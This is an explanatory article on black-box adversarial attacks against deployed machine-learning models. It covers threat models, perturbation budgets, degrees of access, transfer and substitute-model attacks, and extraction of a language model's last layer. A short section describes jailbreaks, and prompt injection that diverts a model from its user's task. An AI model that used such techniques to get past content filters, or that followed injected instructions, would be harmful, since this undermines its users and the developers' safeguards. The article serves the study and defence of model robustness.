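# Black-box attacks as a test of the robustness of deployed machine-learning models

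## Adversarial attacks and what an attacker can see

In a black-box attack, an attacker tries to make a machine-learning model fail by sending it inputs and observing its outputs, without access to its weights or inner workings. Such attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of models under deliberate attack. Spam filters were among the early targets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology dates adversarial examples against simple ones to 2004 in its guide to the field's terms (NIST, 2025). In 2013, two research groups independently showed how to compute changes to an input that make a classifier misclassify it. Image classifiers then became the usual test subject, and much of the work has more recently moved to language models.

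A typical attacker wants to post a forbidden picture on a social-media site, the running example in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). Every upload passes through a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "acceptable" and "inappropriate". If the classifier labels the picture inappropriate, the site blocks it and may slow down, suspend or close the account. The attacker alters the picture and tries again until a version passes. The version that passes is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Each try is a query, and a try that the classifier labels inappropriate is a flagged query. Only the classifier's output determines whether a query is flagged, so a photograph of a puppy counts if the classifier mistakes it for something obscene, while a successful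 adversarial example does not, however offensive the picture.

Researchers classify attacks by the error the attacker wants. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the original input, $\delta$ for the change to it and $c(x)$ for the correct class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier makes any error, so that $f(x+\delta) \neq c(x)$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong answer $\hat{y}$ that the attacker chose in advance, so that $f(x+\delta) = \hat{y}$. Targeted attacks are much harder when there are a thousand classes. The upload filter has only two, so the two kinds of attack are the same, since the only possible error on a forbidden picture is to let it through.

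### Perturbation budgets and the worst case

If the uploader could change the picture without limit, they could replace it with a photograph of a cat, which would pass the filter but show nothing about its robustness. Most research on images therefore sets a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to an input. A norm measures the size of the change $\delta$, which may not exceed a number $\epsilon$. The two most common norms are L-infinity, the largest change to any single value in the image, and L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

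The most common budget in this literature is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. Debenedetti and colleagues use it alongside an L2 budget of 10. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which holds 150,528 values, the L2 budget lets an attacker shift every value by between 6 and 7 steps. This change is hard to see and also falls within the L-infinity budget. Alternatively, the attacker can flip 100 values from one end of the range to the other and leave the rest alone, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

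A budget makes it possible to define robustness exactly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give as one common definition the worst-case loss within the budget. With the symbols introduced above, it reads:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,c(x)\big)\Big]$$

In the formula, $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output on the altered input $x+\delta$ departs from the correct class $c(x)$. The maximum is the loss from the most damaging change $\delta$ whose size, measured by the chosen norm, is at most $\epsilon$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst-case losses over natural inputs, and a model is robust if this average is low. The same paper gives an alternative measure with no fixed limit on the size of the change, which is the average distance from a natural input to its nearest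 adversarial example.

Average performance takes a few hundred or a few thousand samples to estimate, but the maximum is hard to find because there are far too many possible alterations to check them all. Random testing does not solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. An attack is a directed search for a bad $\delta$, and the true worst case is at least as bad as whatever it finds. Testers usually report the results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack reaches its stated goal.

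Small perturbation budgets do not describe real attackers very well, according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Its example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright detector. The viewers are on the pirate's side and put up with cropping, a thick border or a film of a television screen, so the pirate doesn't need to make the change invisible. The uploader is in a similar position, because the picture only has to remain recognisable. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-preserving perturbation and place it among five possible rules for attacks. The strictest rule allows only changes that no human could detect. Looser ones let the attacker start from any input that looks genuine, or any input that carries a required payload, such as a malicious program that still works, and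 the loosest sets no constraint.

The real incidents that NIST collects fit this criticism. In one study, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used optimisation. In late 2020, people made more than 80,000 recorded attempts to cheat the identity service ID.me by wearing masks or submitting deepfakes or other people's pictures.

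Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets, which limit how much an attacker may change an input, are a poor match for real threats. They defend a small budget as a minimum requirement that researchers can state and measure. A model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too, although passing the test does not rule out failure on larger changes.

### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

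The budget is one part of a threat model, a description of the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker that a system is tested against. For the upload filter, the attacker's goal is to get one particular forbidden picture posted. The attacker can change the picture in any way that keeps it recognisable, can upload as many versions as the site allows, and knows little beyond what the site does with each upload. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence. If a company calls its filter "robust" without giving a threat model, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute.

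Attacks are classed as white-box or black-box according to what the attacker knows about the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and the rate at which the loss would rise, so the attacker can follow it step by step towards an error. Some defences make the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot compute the model's gradients, which leaves two broad strategies. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the input on a locally held substitute model and then sends it to the target. In a query-based attack, the attacker refines the input step by step using the target's outputs.

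A black-box attacker may still know a lot about the defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that nobody should rely on keeping a defence's algorithm secret, even in a black-box threat model, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. An attacker who knows the algorithm can build an adaptive attack, which is one designed for that specific defence.

Grey-box access falls between white-box and black-box access, but definitions vary. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of the field, had no middle category and classed an attacker with any information about the model or its training data as white-box. Under NIST's definition, a grey-box attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses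 the term for a limited view of a language model's internals, such as its input embeddings (the numerical form in which the model takes in text) or the log-probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

That last item causes confusion because work on image classifiers treats a returned score as ordinary black-box output. The same kind of number can therefore fall into two categories. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on protecting models from copying, describes an attacker with only a standard subscription as receiving scores, and states that commercial language-model interfaces expose log-probabilities for the likeliest outputs. Still, the split exists because a confidence score is part of the answer a classification service sells, whereas a person using a chatbot sees only text.

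The meaning of "black-box" also depends on who has the access. Charnock and colleagues write about outside evaluators, and their black-box level includes versions of a model without its safety training and the option of switching off its input and output filters. An evaluator with those options cannot see the weights but has much more access than a member of the public.

### Degrees of black-box access

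Even ordinary outsiders have different degrees of black-box access. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a 2023 survey of attacks on image classifiers by Suya, Suri and colleagues, gives the fullest account of these differences. It sorts attacks by four properties of the attacker's situation. The last column of the table below applies this scheme to the uploader.

| Property | Settings, from least to most helpful for the attacker | The uploader |
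|---|---|---|
| Interactive queries before the final attempt | None; some or unlimited | Some, until the site closes the account |
| Feedback from each query | Label only; scores for the top k classes; scores for every class | Label only: posted or blocked |
| Quality of the attacker's own data | No overlap with the target's training data; partial; complete | Partial at best |
| Quantity of the attacker's own data | Too little to train a useful model; enough | Probably enough, from public images |

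Under hard-label feedback, the system returns only its decision, so an uploader whose tenth version of a picture is blocked cannot tell whether it came closer to passing than the ninth. If the site also displayed its confidence, and this dropped from 97% to 91%, the uploader would know that the last change had helped, even though the picture was still blocked. This is why Suya and colleagues count a score for even the top class alone as more information than a label. A full set of scores is more useful still, especially to a targeted attacker, because a system that returns only the top k scores may not initially show one for the attacker's chosen class.

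Suya and colleagues searched the main security, machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2014 to 2023, followed citations in both directions, and collected 164 attacks. Only one had been built explicitly for top-k feedback, in which the model returns scores for only its k highest-scoring classes. This surprised them, because top-k feedback is what an attacker is most likely to get from a commercial service. Clarifai, an image-recognition company, returned scores for at most 200 classes, and Google's Cloud Vision draws on tens of thousands of labels, which few customers would want in full. Attacks that rely on a score for every class are hard to adapt to this setting. Attacks that need only a label work unchanged, since the attacker can ignore the scores. In the survey's trial, one of these mostly did better than attacks built to use top-k scores.

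The gap has since narrowed a little. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) presents an attack for the top-k setting and lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM among the companies whose vision services return top-k results. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) also describes top-k scores as common in computer-vision services. But *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still divides query-based attacks into those that receive a vector of scores and those that receive only a label, with a cap on the number of queries.

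Crossing the survey's four properties gives 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. In eight of those 12, the attacker has plenty of data, but it resembles the target's training set only partly or not at all. They suspect that this case is the most relevant in practice, because hardly anyone can sample from a company's private collection, while anyone can collect roughly similar pictures from the internet. However, the gap is partly a result of how they classify attacks. They put an attacker who downloads a ready-made model under "too little data", because that attacker has gathered none, and many transfer attacks work this way.

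A model can run on the attacker's own machine and still be a black box if it sits inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that keeps the weights encrypted. The weights and gradients stay hidden, but the attacker can query the model as often as the hardware permits, perhaps receiving scores for every class. No company is watching or able to close an account, so this attacker is far better off than one who must upload inputs to a company's service. Debenedetti and colleagues mention similar situations, such as the face or fingerprint check on a phone. The access remains black-box only while the protection holds. Papernot and colleagues noted in 2016 that an attacker might reverse-engineer a model shipped to smartphones, which would turn the attack into a white-box one.

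In the second case, a criminal emails malware to a victim whose computer runs a malware detector. Only the victim sees the detector's verdict, so the criminal gets no feedback before the real attempt. A definition that requires the attacker to see outputs would, interpreted strictly, exclude this case. Suya and colleagues include it as black-box access without interactive queries, the hardest setting in their scheme. This is sensible because the attacker knows even less about the model than the uploader does. Query-based attacks are impossible here, so the criminal has to prepare with local resources, usually a substitute model. If the criminal can buy a copy of the same detector, the attack becomes interactive, and the criminal can practice on the copy as much as they like.

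The term "black-box" specifies what the attacker cannot see, but not how many tries the attacker gets or how much each try reveals. A result from the enclave case is therefore weak evidence about the email case.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

One attack on language models is the jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. Another is prompt injection, in which a third party plants text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" when users themselves type text that overrides the developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injection often harms the user, and is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

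Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both feasible with black-box access. A jailbreaker with a chat window can see the model's replies, but someone who plants text in a web page may not see what the model does after reading it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences against both, calls them instances of the same problems that adversarial machine learning had already studied for a decade. It also notes that people regularly write successful jailbreaks and prompt injections by hand, whereas researchers considered it infeasible to make adversarial examples that way.

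Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the differences much further and in effect argue that the formula for worst-case loss no longer works for language models. The formula takes the maximum loss over inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of an original. Images need that limit because the right answer depends on the input: if the attacker replaces the cat with a dog, "dog" is correct. A developer who wants a model never to give instructions for making a weapon wants this to hold for every input, so there is no original to stay close to and no natural choice of $\epsilon$. The loss has no agreed form either, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge the replies, and many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Success is easier to define for prompt injection,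 since an unauthorised email has either been sent or not, but the space of possible inputs is just as large.

Searching for an attack is also harder with text than with images. Pixel values vary almost continuously and text does not, so gradients are a weaker guide even for attackers who have them. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that human experts often found the best attacks on language models, whereas automated white-box methods had outperformed people on image classifiers.

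They also present two opposing views. The first is that jailbreaks should be the easier problem, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context, while an image classifier has to label every input correctly. They reply that a user can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, so that no single answer is the one to block. The second view is that the field has only stopped simplifying the problem, since real attackers never kept their pixel changes within 8/255. The example of the pirated boxing match supports this view. Jailbreaks are unlike small pixel changes, but they are a good deal like the evasion that Gilmer and colleagues described in 2018, where the attacker may change the input in any way that still serves their purpose. The measurement problem remains, because someone has to read the language model's reply and judge whether it would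 have helped the attacker, whereas anyone can check whether the boxing match is still on the air.

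## The argument for testing as an outside attacker

The uploader in the running example has never seen the classifier's weights. Several researchers have argued that whoever tests the classifier should work under the same restriction. Their argument has three premises, which the papers often leave implicit:

1. People who attack a deployed model see only its inputs and outputs.
2. A security test should give the tester the same access as the attacker.
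3. A test on those terms measures the real risk.

Some critics of testing as an outside attacker think that a black-box tester knows too little about the model, and others think that the tester puts in more effort than any real attacker would.

### How the argument developed

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that making adversarial examples had previously required either knowledge of the model's internals or a large labelled training set. They instead assumed an attacker with an ordinary customer's access, who can send inputs to a classifier on another company's servers and see only the labels it returns. They had automated services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google train classifiers, then attacked these without information about their architecture or weights, using adversarial examples prepared on a substitute model. MetaMind's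 classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. Papernot and colleagues called these the first correctly blinded experiments on adversarial examples as a security risk. However, the classifiers belonged to the researchers' own accounts, and no website depended on them.

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, looked for sounds that a phone would act on but its owner would not understand. Their black-box attacker can play recordings to a speech recogniser and read its transcriptions, in private and for as long as needed. The attacker strips a spoken command of features that people use and recognisers mostly ignore. If the recogniser can no longer transcribe the result, the attacker restores some detail, and if a person can still understand it, the attacker removes more.

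The researchers played the commands through loudspeakers about three metres from two phones, in a conference room with added background noise. They also paid online workers to transcribe the recordings. The table gives the share of trials in which phones and people understood each command.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
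| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked well on the phrase that wakes the phone but failed on the emergency call, which people understood far more often than the phones did. With white-box access to a speech recogniser, the same researchers made commands that people could not understand at all, so the black-box test understated how severe the weakness was. But the test on real phones also showed a practical limit on the attack, since the phones did not respond to a loudspeaker more than 3.5 metres away.

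Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued for attacks that use only the system's final decision, since deployed systems rarely return scores. They were also concerned that researchers had declared models robust too early, because a defence can make an attack fail without removing the adversarial examples. It can mask its gradients, or add random elements that spoil an attacker's estimate of them. Such defences do less to stop an attack that needs only decisions. Brendel and colleagues tried their attack on two of Clarifai's models, which recognise brands and celebrities. They also noted that the method of Papernot and colleagues had worked on simple data such as handwritten digits, but that nobody had yet shown it working on more varied natural images.

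*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) sorted earlier attacks partly by whether they needed information from the target's training or only the ability to query it. By then there were many black-box attacks, but researchers had tried few of them on systems in use. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk he gave in 2021 while at Google, Nicholas Carlini scored attack research on three criteria: new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. Several of the attacks he scored failed at least one criterion, and ad blocking was the only area that met all three. He suggested content filters as a target, where the attacker has few queries and knows neither the network's architecture nor how the site processes images. Malware detectors are harder still, because they allow almost no queries and small limits on the norm of a change are not meaningful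 for malware.

Carlini favored attacking real systems because he wanted researchers to find new problems, and he thought real systems would expose the limits of researchers' current tools. He did not present such attacks as a measure of risk, so his reason differs from the third premise.

A year later, Carlini (2022) was gloomier in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. He compared the field with symmetric-key cryptography, which had taken about six years to reach AES, a cipher he called "basically perfect". Researchers on adversarial examples had already spent longer than that and were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. He separated three aims: robustness in general, robustness against worst-case attacks and robustness against practical attacks. He thought "we still have a chance" at the third, and he asked for more work on practical systems.

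Two papers from 2023 are of the kind he wanted. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) begin by noting that real adversaries rarely have white-box access. They object that researchers had mostly tested decision-only attacks on bare models, without the resizing or compression that a working system applies first. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, in their upload-filter paper, also account for the site's ability to punish the sender of a flagged query.

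Carlini was also the lead author of the 2019 guidelines on evaluating robustness, which cover only white-box evaluation. Carlini and colleagues explain that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the other way around. This is compatible with the case for testing as an outsider, because the guidelines and the black-box papers serve different purposes. The guidelines are for people who propose a defence and want others to believe in it, and a defence is more credible the more its testers knew. The black-box papers report attacks, which are more alarming when the attacker needed to know less, since readers want to know whether someone outside the company could do the same.

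### What attackers can see

The premise that attackers see only inputs and outputs is false for many deployed models. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by academics and staff of Meta, Norton and the AI-security firm Robust Intelligence, lists systems with public source code, including the driving software OpenPilot. It also cites a 2021 study of mobile apps, which found that 41% of those using machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Someone who installs such an app can extract the model and gain white-box access to it. A leak would give attackers the same access to a private model, possibly without its owner's knowledge.

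Customers can also recover part of a private model by querying it, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed. The last layer of a language model is a matrix $W$. It turns an internal vector of length $h$ into $l$ scores, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. If $g(p)$ is the internal vector for a prompt $p$, the scores are

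$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, whereas $h$ is typically a few thousand. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same $h$ columns of $W$, whatever the prompt. Once an attacker has collected $h$ independent lists, any further list is a combination of those, so the attacker can find $h$ by counting the independent lists. For Pythia 1.4B, whose weights are public, the count is 2,048. The same lists also determine $W$, up to an unknown $h$-by-$h$ matrix.

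With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models available in January 2024. They extracted the whole last layer of two older ones, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They recovered only $h$ from two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost ten times as much. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were right.

The attacker gains only one layer, and cannot compute the model's gradients without the others. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack further and no immediate practical consequence. The result matters here because the attack relied on log-probabilities and a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, two features of the companies' interfaces that had not looked like security risks. After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed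 their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. An outsider's view of a model therefore depends on details that a company may change at any time, so a black-box result needs a date and a description of the interface.

Researchers have also extracted other parts of language models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists prompts and the decoding algorithm, which selects the next token. An attacker may not need exact parts. Distillation produces an approximate copy by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and Carlini and colleagues left open whether their exact method adds any danger beyond that. In 2026, researchers were still designing protections, such as *Caliber*, against copying by ordinary subscribers. An attacker who starts with only outputs may still be able to compute gradients by using a rough copy as a substitute model, as Papernot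 and colleagues did in 2016.

Other attackers see less than the premise assumes. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's defences against spam as a funnel with four layers. The first screens for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for activity unlike that of ordinary users. Only the last contains the content classifiers that researchers usually attack. An uploader whose picture disappears typically cannot tell which layer flagged it. A further component decides whether to ban the user, remove the content, demand a CAPTCHA or wait, so the same picture may produce different responses on different days. This uploader would get less clear feedback than even the single bit, posted or blocked, in the running example.

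Phishers, who build fake login pages to collect passwords, are in a worse position. To learn whether the commercial detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied had flagged their page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detectors, which do not invite queries from outsiders. The abstract of a 2021 talk, *Does Adversarial Machine Learning Research Matter?*, criticizes the attackers in academic papers more generally as either too strong or too weak to be realistic.

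### Kerckhoffs' principle and the purpose of a test

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, designers may rely on the secrecy of a key but not on the secrecy of the algorithm. This is a reason for a company to give testers its model's weights even if it keeps them private from everyone else.

Carlini and colleagues apply this distinction to machine learning in their 2019 guidelines. They let a defender keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets these conditions, because an attacker who knows the distribution still cannot predict the next draw. A single random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they received.

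Keeping a model's weights secret may delay an attacker, but a company should not rest a claim of security on it. To replace the weights, the company has to train a new model, and the old adversarial examples may well work on that one too, since they often carry over between models for the same task. Queries can also reveal some of the weights, as the extraction of a language model's last layer shows.

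Kerckhoffs' principle is a rule about what designers may rely on, and it does not imply that every tester must have the weights. A site's operators may want to answer a different question, such as how many forbidden pictures will get through next month, and most of that month's uploaders will not have the weights.

The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues allow testing as an outside attacker, because they tie the method of an evaluation to its motive. They give three common motives. Some researchers want to stop a real adversary, such as a spammer or a malware author. Some want to know a system's worst-case behaviour, because if a determined attacker cannot make it fail, chance events are unlikely to do so either. Others want to compare machines with people. An attacker's small changes to the input can make a model no more accurate than random guessing on tasks where it otherwise outperforms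 humans, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy does not.

Testing as an outside attacker suits the operator of a spam filter, whose real opponents have limited access. It suits the maker of a self-driving car much less. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial reason to make a car misread a road sign, but the maker still needs to know the worst case, and restricting the tester's access would only mean finding fewer failures. When the purpose is to compare a model with human perception, there is no attacker whose access the tester could copy. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), a post on the AI-safety research site Alignment Forum, makes a similar distinction and adds that journalists and policymakers often miss it.

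Researchers disagree about how little the attacker in a test may know. According to the guidelines, there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and a co-author once tested defences against such an attacker, but only to show that some failed even then. The guidelines report that the two regretted not stating this purpose explicitly and discouraged others from citing the work to support such tests. Apruzzese and colleagues are more lenient. They praise an evaluation of FlowLens, a system that infers from network traffic which website someone is visiting, because it began with attackers who did not know that FlowLens existed and then gave them more knowledge and power. They also defend research on protection against attackers with limited knowledge, whom they consider a likely threat in practice.

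The guidelines make the stronger case when someone claims that a defence works, because an attacker can discover a filter by running into it. But an attacker can know about the filter, and even its general design, without having the weights. Both the uploader and a competent black-box tester are in this position.

### Do real attackers optimise?

Practitioners have a different complaint, which is that "Real attackers guess". Industry participants said this repeatedly at a July 2022 research seminar on machine-learning security, according to the slides Apruzzese and colleagues made for their paper. If that is right, an optimised black-box attack may be nearly as artificial as a white-box one, and its success rate is a poor measure of real risk.

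Their main evidence is the phishing study in NIST's collection. Two of the researchers picked out its 100 examples by eye from pages that the detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. The phisher had altered the styling of the company's name in 25 of the examples. The logo was blurry in 23, 20 involved cropping, and 16 left out the company's name. Phishers have used some of these tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

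The study does not prove that phishers never optimise. An examiner cannot easily tell from a finished page whether someone computed it or guessed, and the slides' conclusion on whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it leaves out fully successful attacks, which would have produced a confident verdict of "harmless" and might never have reached an analyst.

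Other sources give similar evidence, with similar gaps. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" found two, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six. The database can include only failures that somebody noticed and reported. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) tried to fill this gap by surveying practitioners about incidents that never reached the press, and concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Many had no malicious attacker outside academia, and in some, academics had attacked production systems without meaning harm. The early experiments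 on Clarifai and the three cloud services were of this last kind, so they show that an attack is possible but not whether anyone would use it to cause harm.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable signature, not the optimisation. He also asked why a company should give priority to adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already get past its detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that it is unrealistic for research to assume a weak attacker would use a sophisticated method if simpler means could achieve the same goal. They found little attention to such matters in 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% experimented on real systems, and 27% did not mention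 economics at all.

A 2021 contest shows how the choice of method depends on which resources the attacker has to conserve. Contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, each of which returned a probability. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by number of queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had first planned to copy the detectors by querying them, but gave this up when they saw that the leaders had needed only a few hundred queries. They relied instead on their knowledge of web pages and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, having used 320 queries. The fourth team sent 9,982, apparently with an automated method that took little human effort. Its attack ranked last of the four, but a criminal with little time and no need to limit queries might well prefer it.

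Large sites can limit an attacker's queries. Facebook's first layer exists partly to stop repeated automated queries over a short period. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a 2025 paper, reports that attacks on commercial cloud services do worse than the literature suggests. Earlier studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, and the paper attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers ran their tests.

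More recent work has not overturned the finding about real attackers. The 2026 paper on network intrusion cites Apruzzese to show that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It describes blind changes, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack in that field. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients. Its main attack uses gradients to choose which changes to a file to try, but the paper assumes that an attacker who does not compute them would run much the same search, picking candidates at random and keeping the best one.

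That answer is persuasive for attackers who get feedback. A phisher who blurs a logo, finds the page blocked and blurs the logo more is running a slow query-based attack. Guessing and optimising differ mainly in how many tries they need, and a published attack shows how far someone could get with patience or a good tool. The answer does not help with attackers who get no feedback, or with those who don't need the model to make a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues mention researchers who made real autonomous cars stop by showing them "phantom" figures with no depth. The cars' systems responded as their developers intended, so a test that counts only the model's mistakes would have missed the attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also points out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

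Even a test with a realistic attack provides only part of a risk estimate. Apruzzese and colleagues propose that the defender first compare the attacker's costs and benefits to judge how likely an attack is, and then consider the damage it would do. Suppose that each month ten people run an optimised attack on the upload filter and succeed 60% of the time, while 10,000 people crop their pictures and succeed 5% of the time. Six forbidden pictures get through by optimisation and 500 by cropping. A tester who reported only the 60% success rate would identify the attack most likely to succeed but overlook cropping, which causes most of the filter's failures.

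### Present exposure and lasting claims

A narrower version of the argument holds. A tester who attacks the whole system through its public interface, and who tries cropping and blurring before more sophisticated methods, learns what an outsider could do to it now. If the forbidden picture appears on the site, the company cannot object that the tester had inside help. If the company also knows how often people try each method, it can estimate how many forbidden pictures are getting through.

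The argument is weaker when a company wants to certify a defence, because a certificate also covers future attackers, who may have a leaked copy of the model or a tool that does in an hour what took the Kaspersky team 42 days. The 2019 guidelines call robustness a negative goal, since the defender has to show that no attack works. If a black-box tester fails to get a picture past the filter, that is only weak evidence that no attack works, because the failure may be due to the tester's limited access rather than the filter's strength.

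## Attacks built on a substitute model

An uploader who cannot compute the gradients of the site's classifier can still compute those of another model. A transfer attack does this in three steps:

1. The attacker downloads or trains a substitute model for the same task, such as a classifier that separates acceptable pictures from inappropriate ones.
2. The attacker uses the substitute's gradients to alter the forbidden picture until the substitute accepts it.
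3. The attacker uploads the altered picture, hoping that the site's classifier makes the same mistake.

The trial and error happens on the attacker's own computer, so the site may see only one upload.

The simplest way to alter the picture is the fast gradient sign method. Write $s$ for the substitute and keep the other symbols as before. The altered picture $x'$ is

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(s(x),\,c(x))\big)$$

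The method raises each value in the image by $\epsilon$ where the gradient $\nabla_x L$ is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where the gradient is negative, which uses the whole L-infinity budget in one step. Stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. The target $f$ does not appear in the formula, so the attack works only if $f$ and the substitute $s$ make the same errors.

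### Why models share errors

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions separated by decision boundaries. Models that learn the same task tend to have similar boundaries, so a change that pushes an image across one model's boundary often pushes it across another's. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single small changes that make a network misclassify most natural images they are added to. The same changes also worked well on other networks, which they took as a sign that the networks' boundaries are correlated. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients were correlated with the target's.

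*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) recounts several explanations for why an attack built on one model can work on another. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that some features of an image predict its class well even though a tiny change can alter them. Training for accuracy favours such features in any model, so different models come to depend on the same fragile patterns. Other researchers put more weight on the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients.

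If attacks transfer because the two models learn shared patterns in the data, transfer should weaken when the models are trained on different data. Suya and colleagues report that it does, often by a lot. When the labels differ, the attacker also has to guess how the substitute's classes correspond to the target's. A site may ban swimwear images that a public dataset labels as harmless, and a substitute trained on that dataset would have the boundary between allowed and banned images in the wrong place.

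Architecture seems to matter less. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the attack to targets and substitutes that were not neural networks. When Papernot and colleagues tested the effect of architecture on handwritten digits, 76% of the examples made on a copy of the target's architecture transferred, compared with 43% to 66% for eight other architectures. They called the effect limited, which understates the difference in that test, but the rates for the other eight rose to between 72% and 80% when the attacker could make larger changes.

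### Training a substitute on the target's answers

An attacker who lacks labelled data can get the labels from the target. In the 2016 attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google, Papernot and colleagues began with about 100 images of digits, asked the target to label them, and trained a first substitute on the answers. They then made a new input from each old one:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s_y(x)\big)$$

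Here $y$ is the target's label for $x$, $s_y$ is the substitute's score for that label, and $\lambda$ is a small step, usually 0.1. The target labelled the new inputs, and the researchers retrained the substitute on the enlarged set, then repeated the process. The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The formula concentrates the queries where the substitute's output is changing, which helps the substitute learn the target's boundaries. When the researchers added random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

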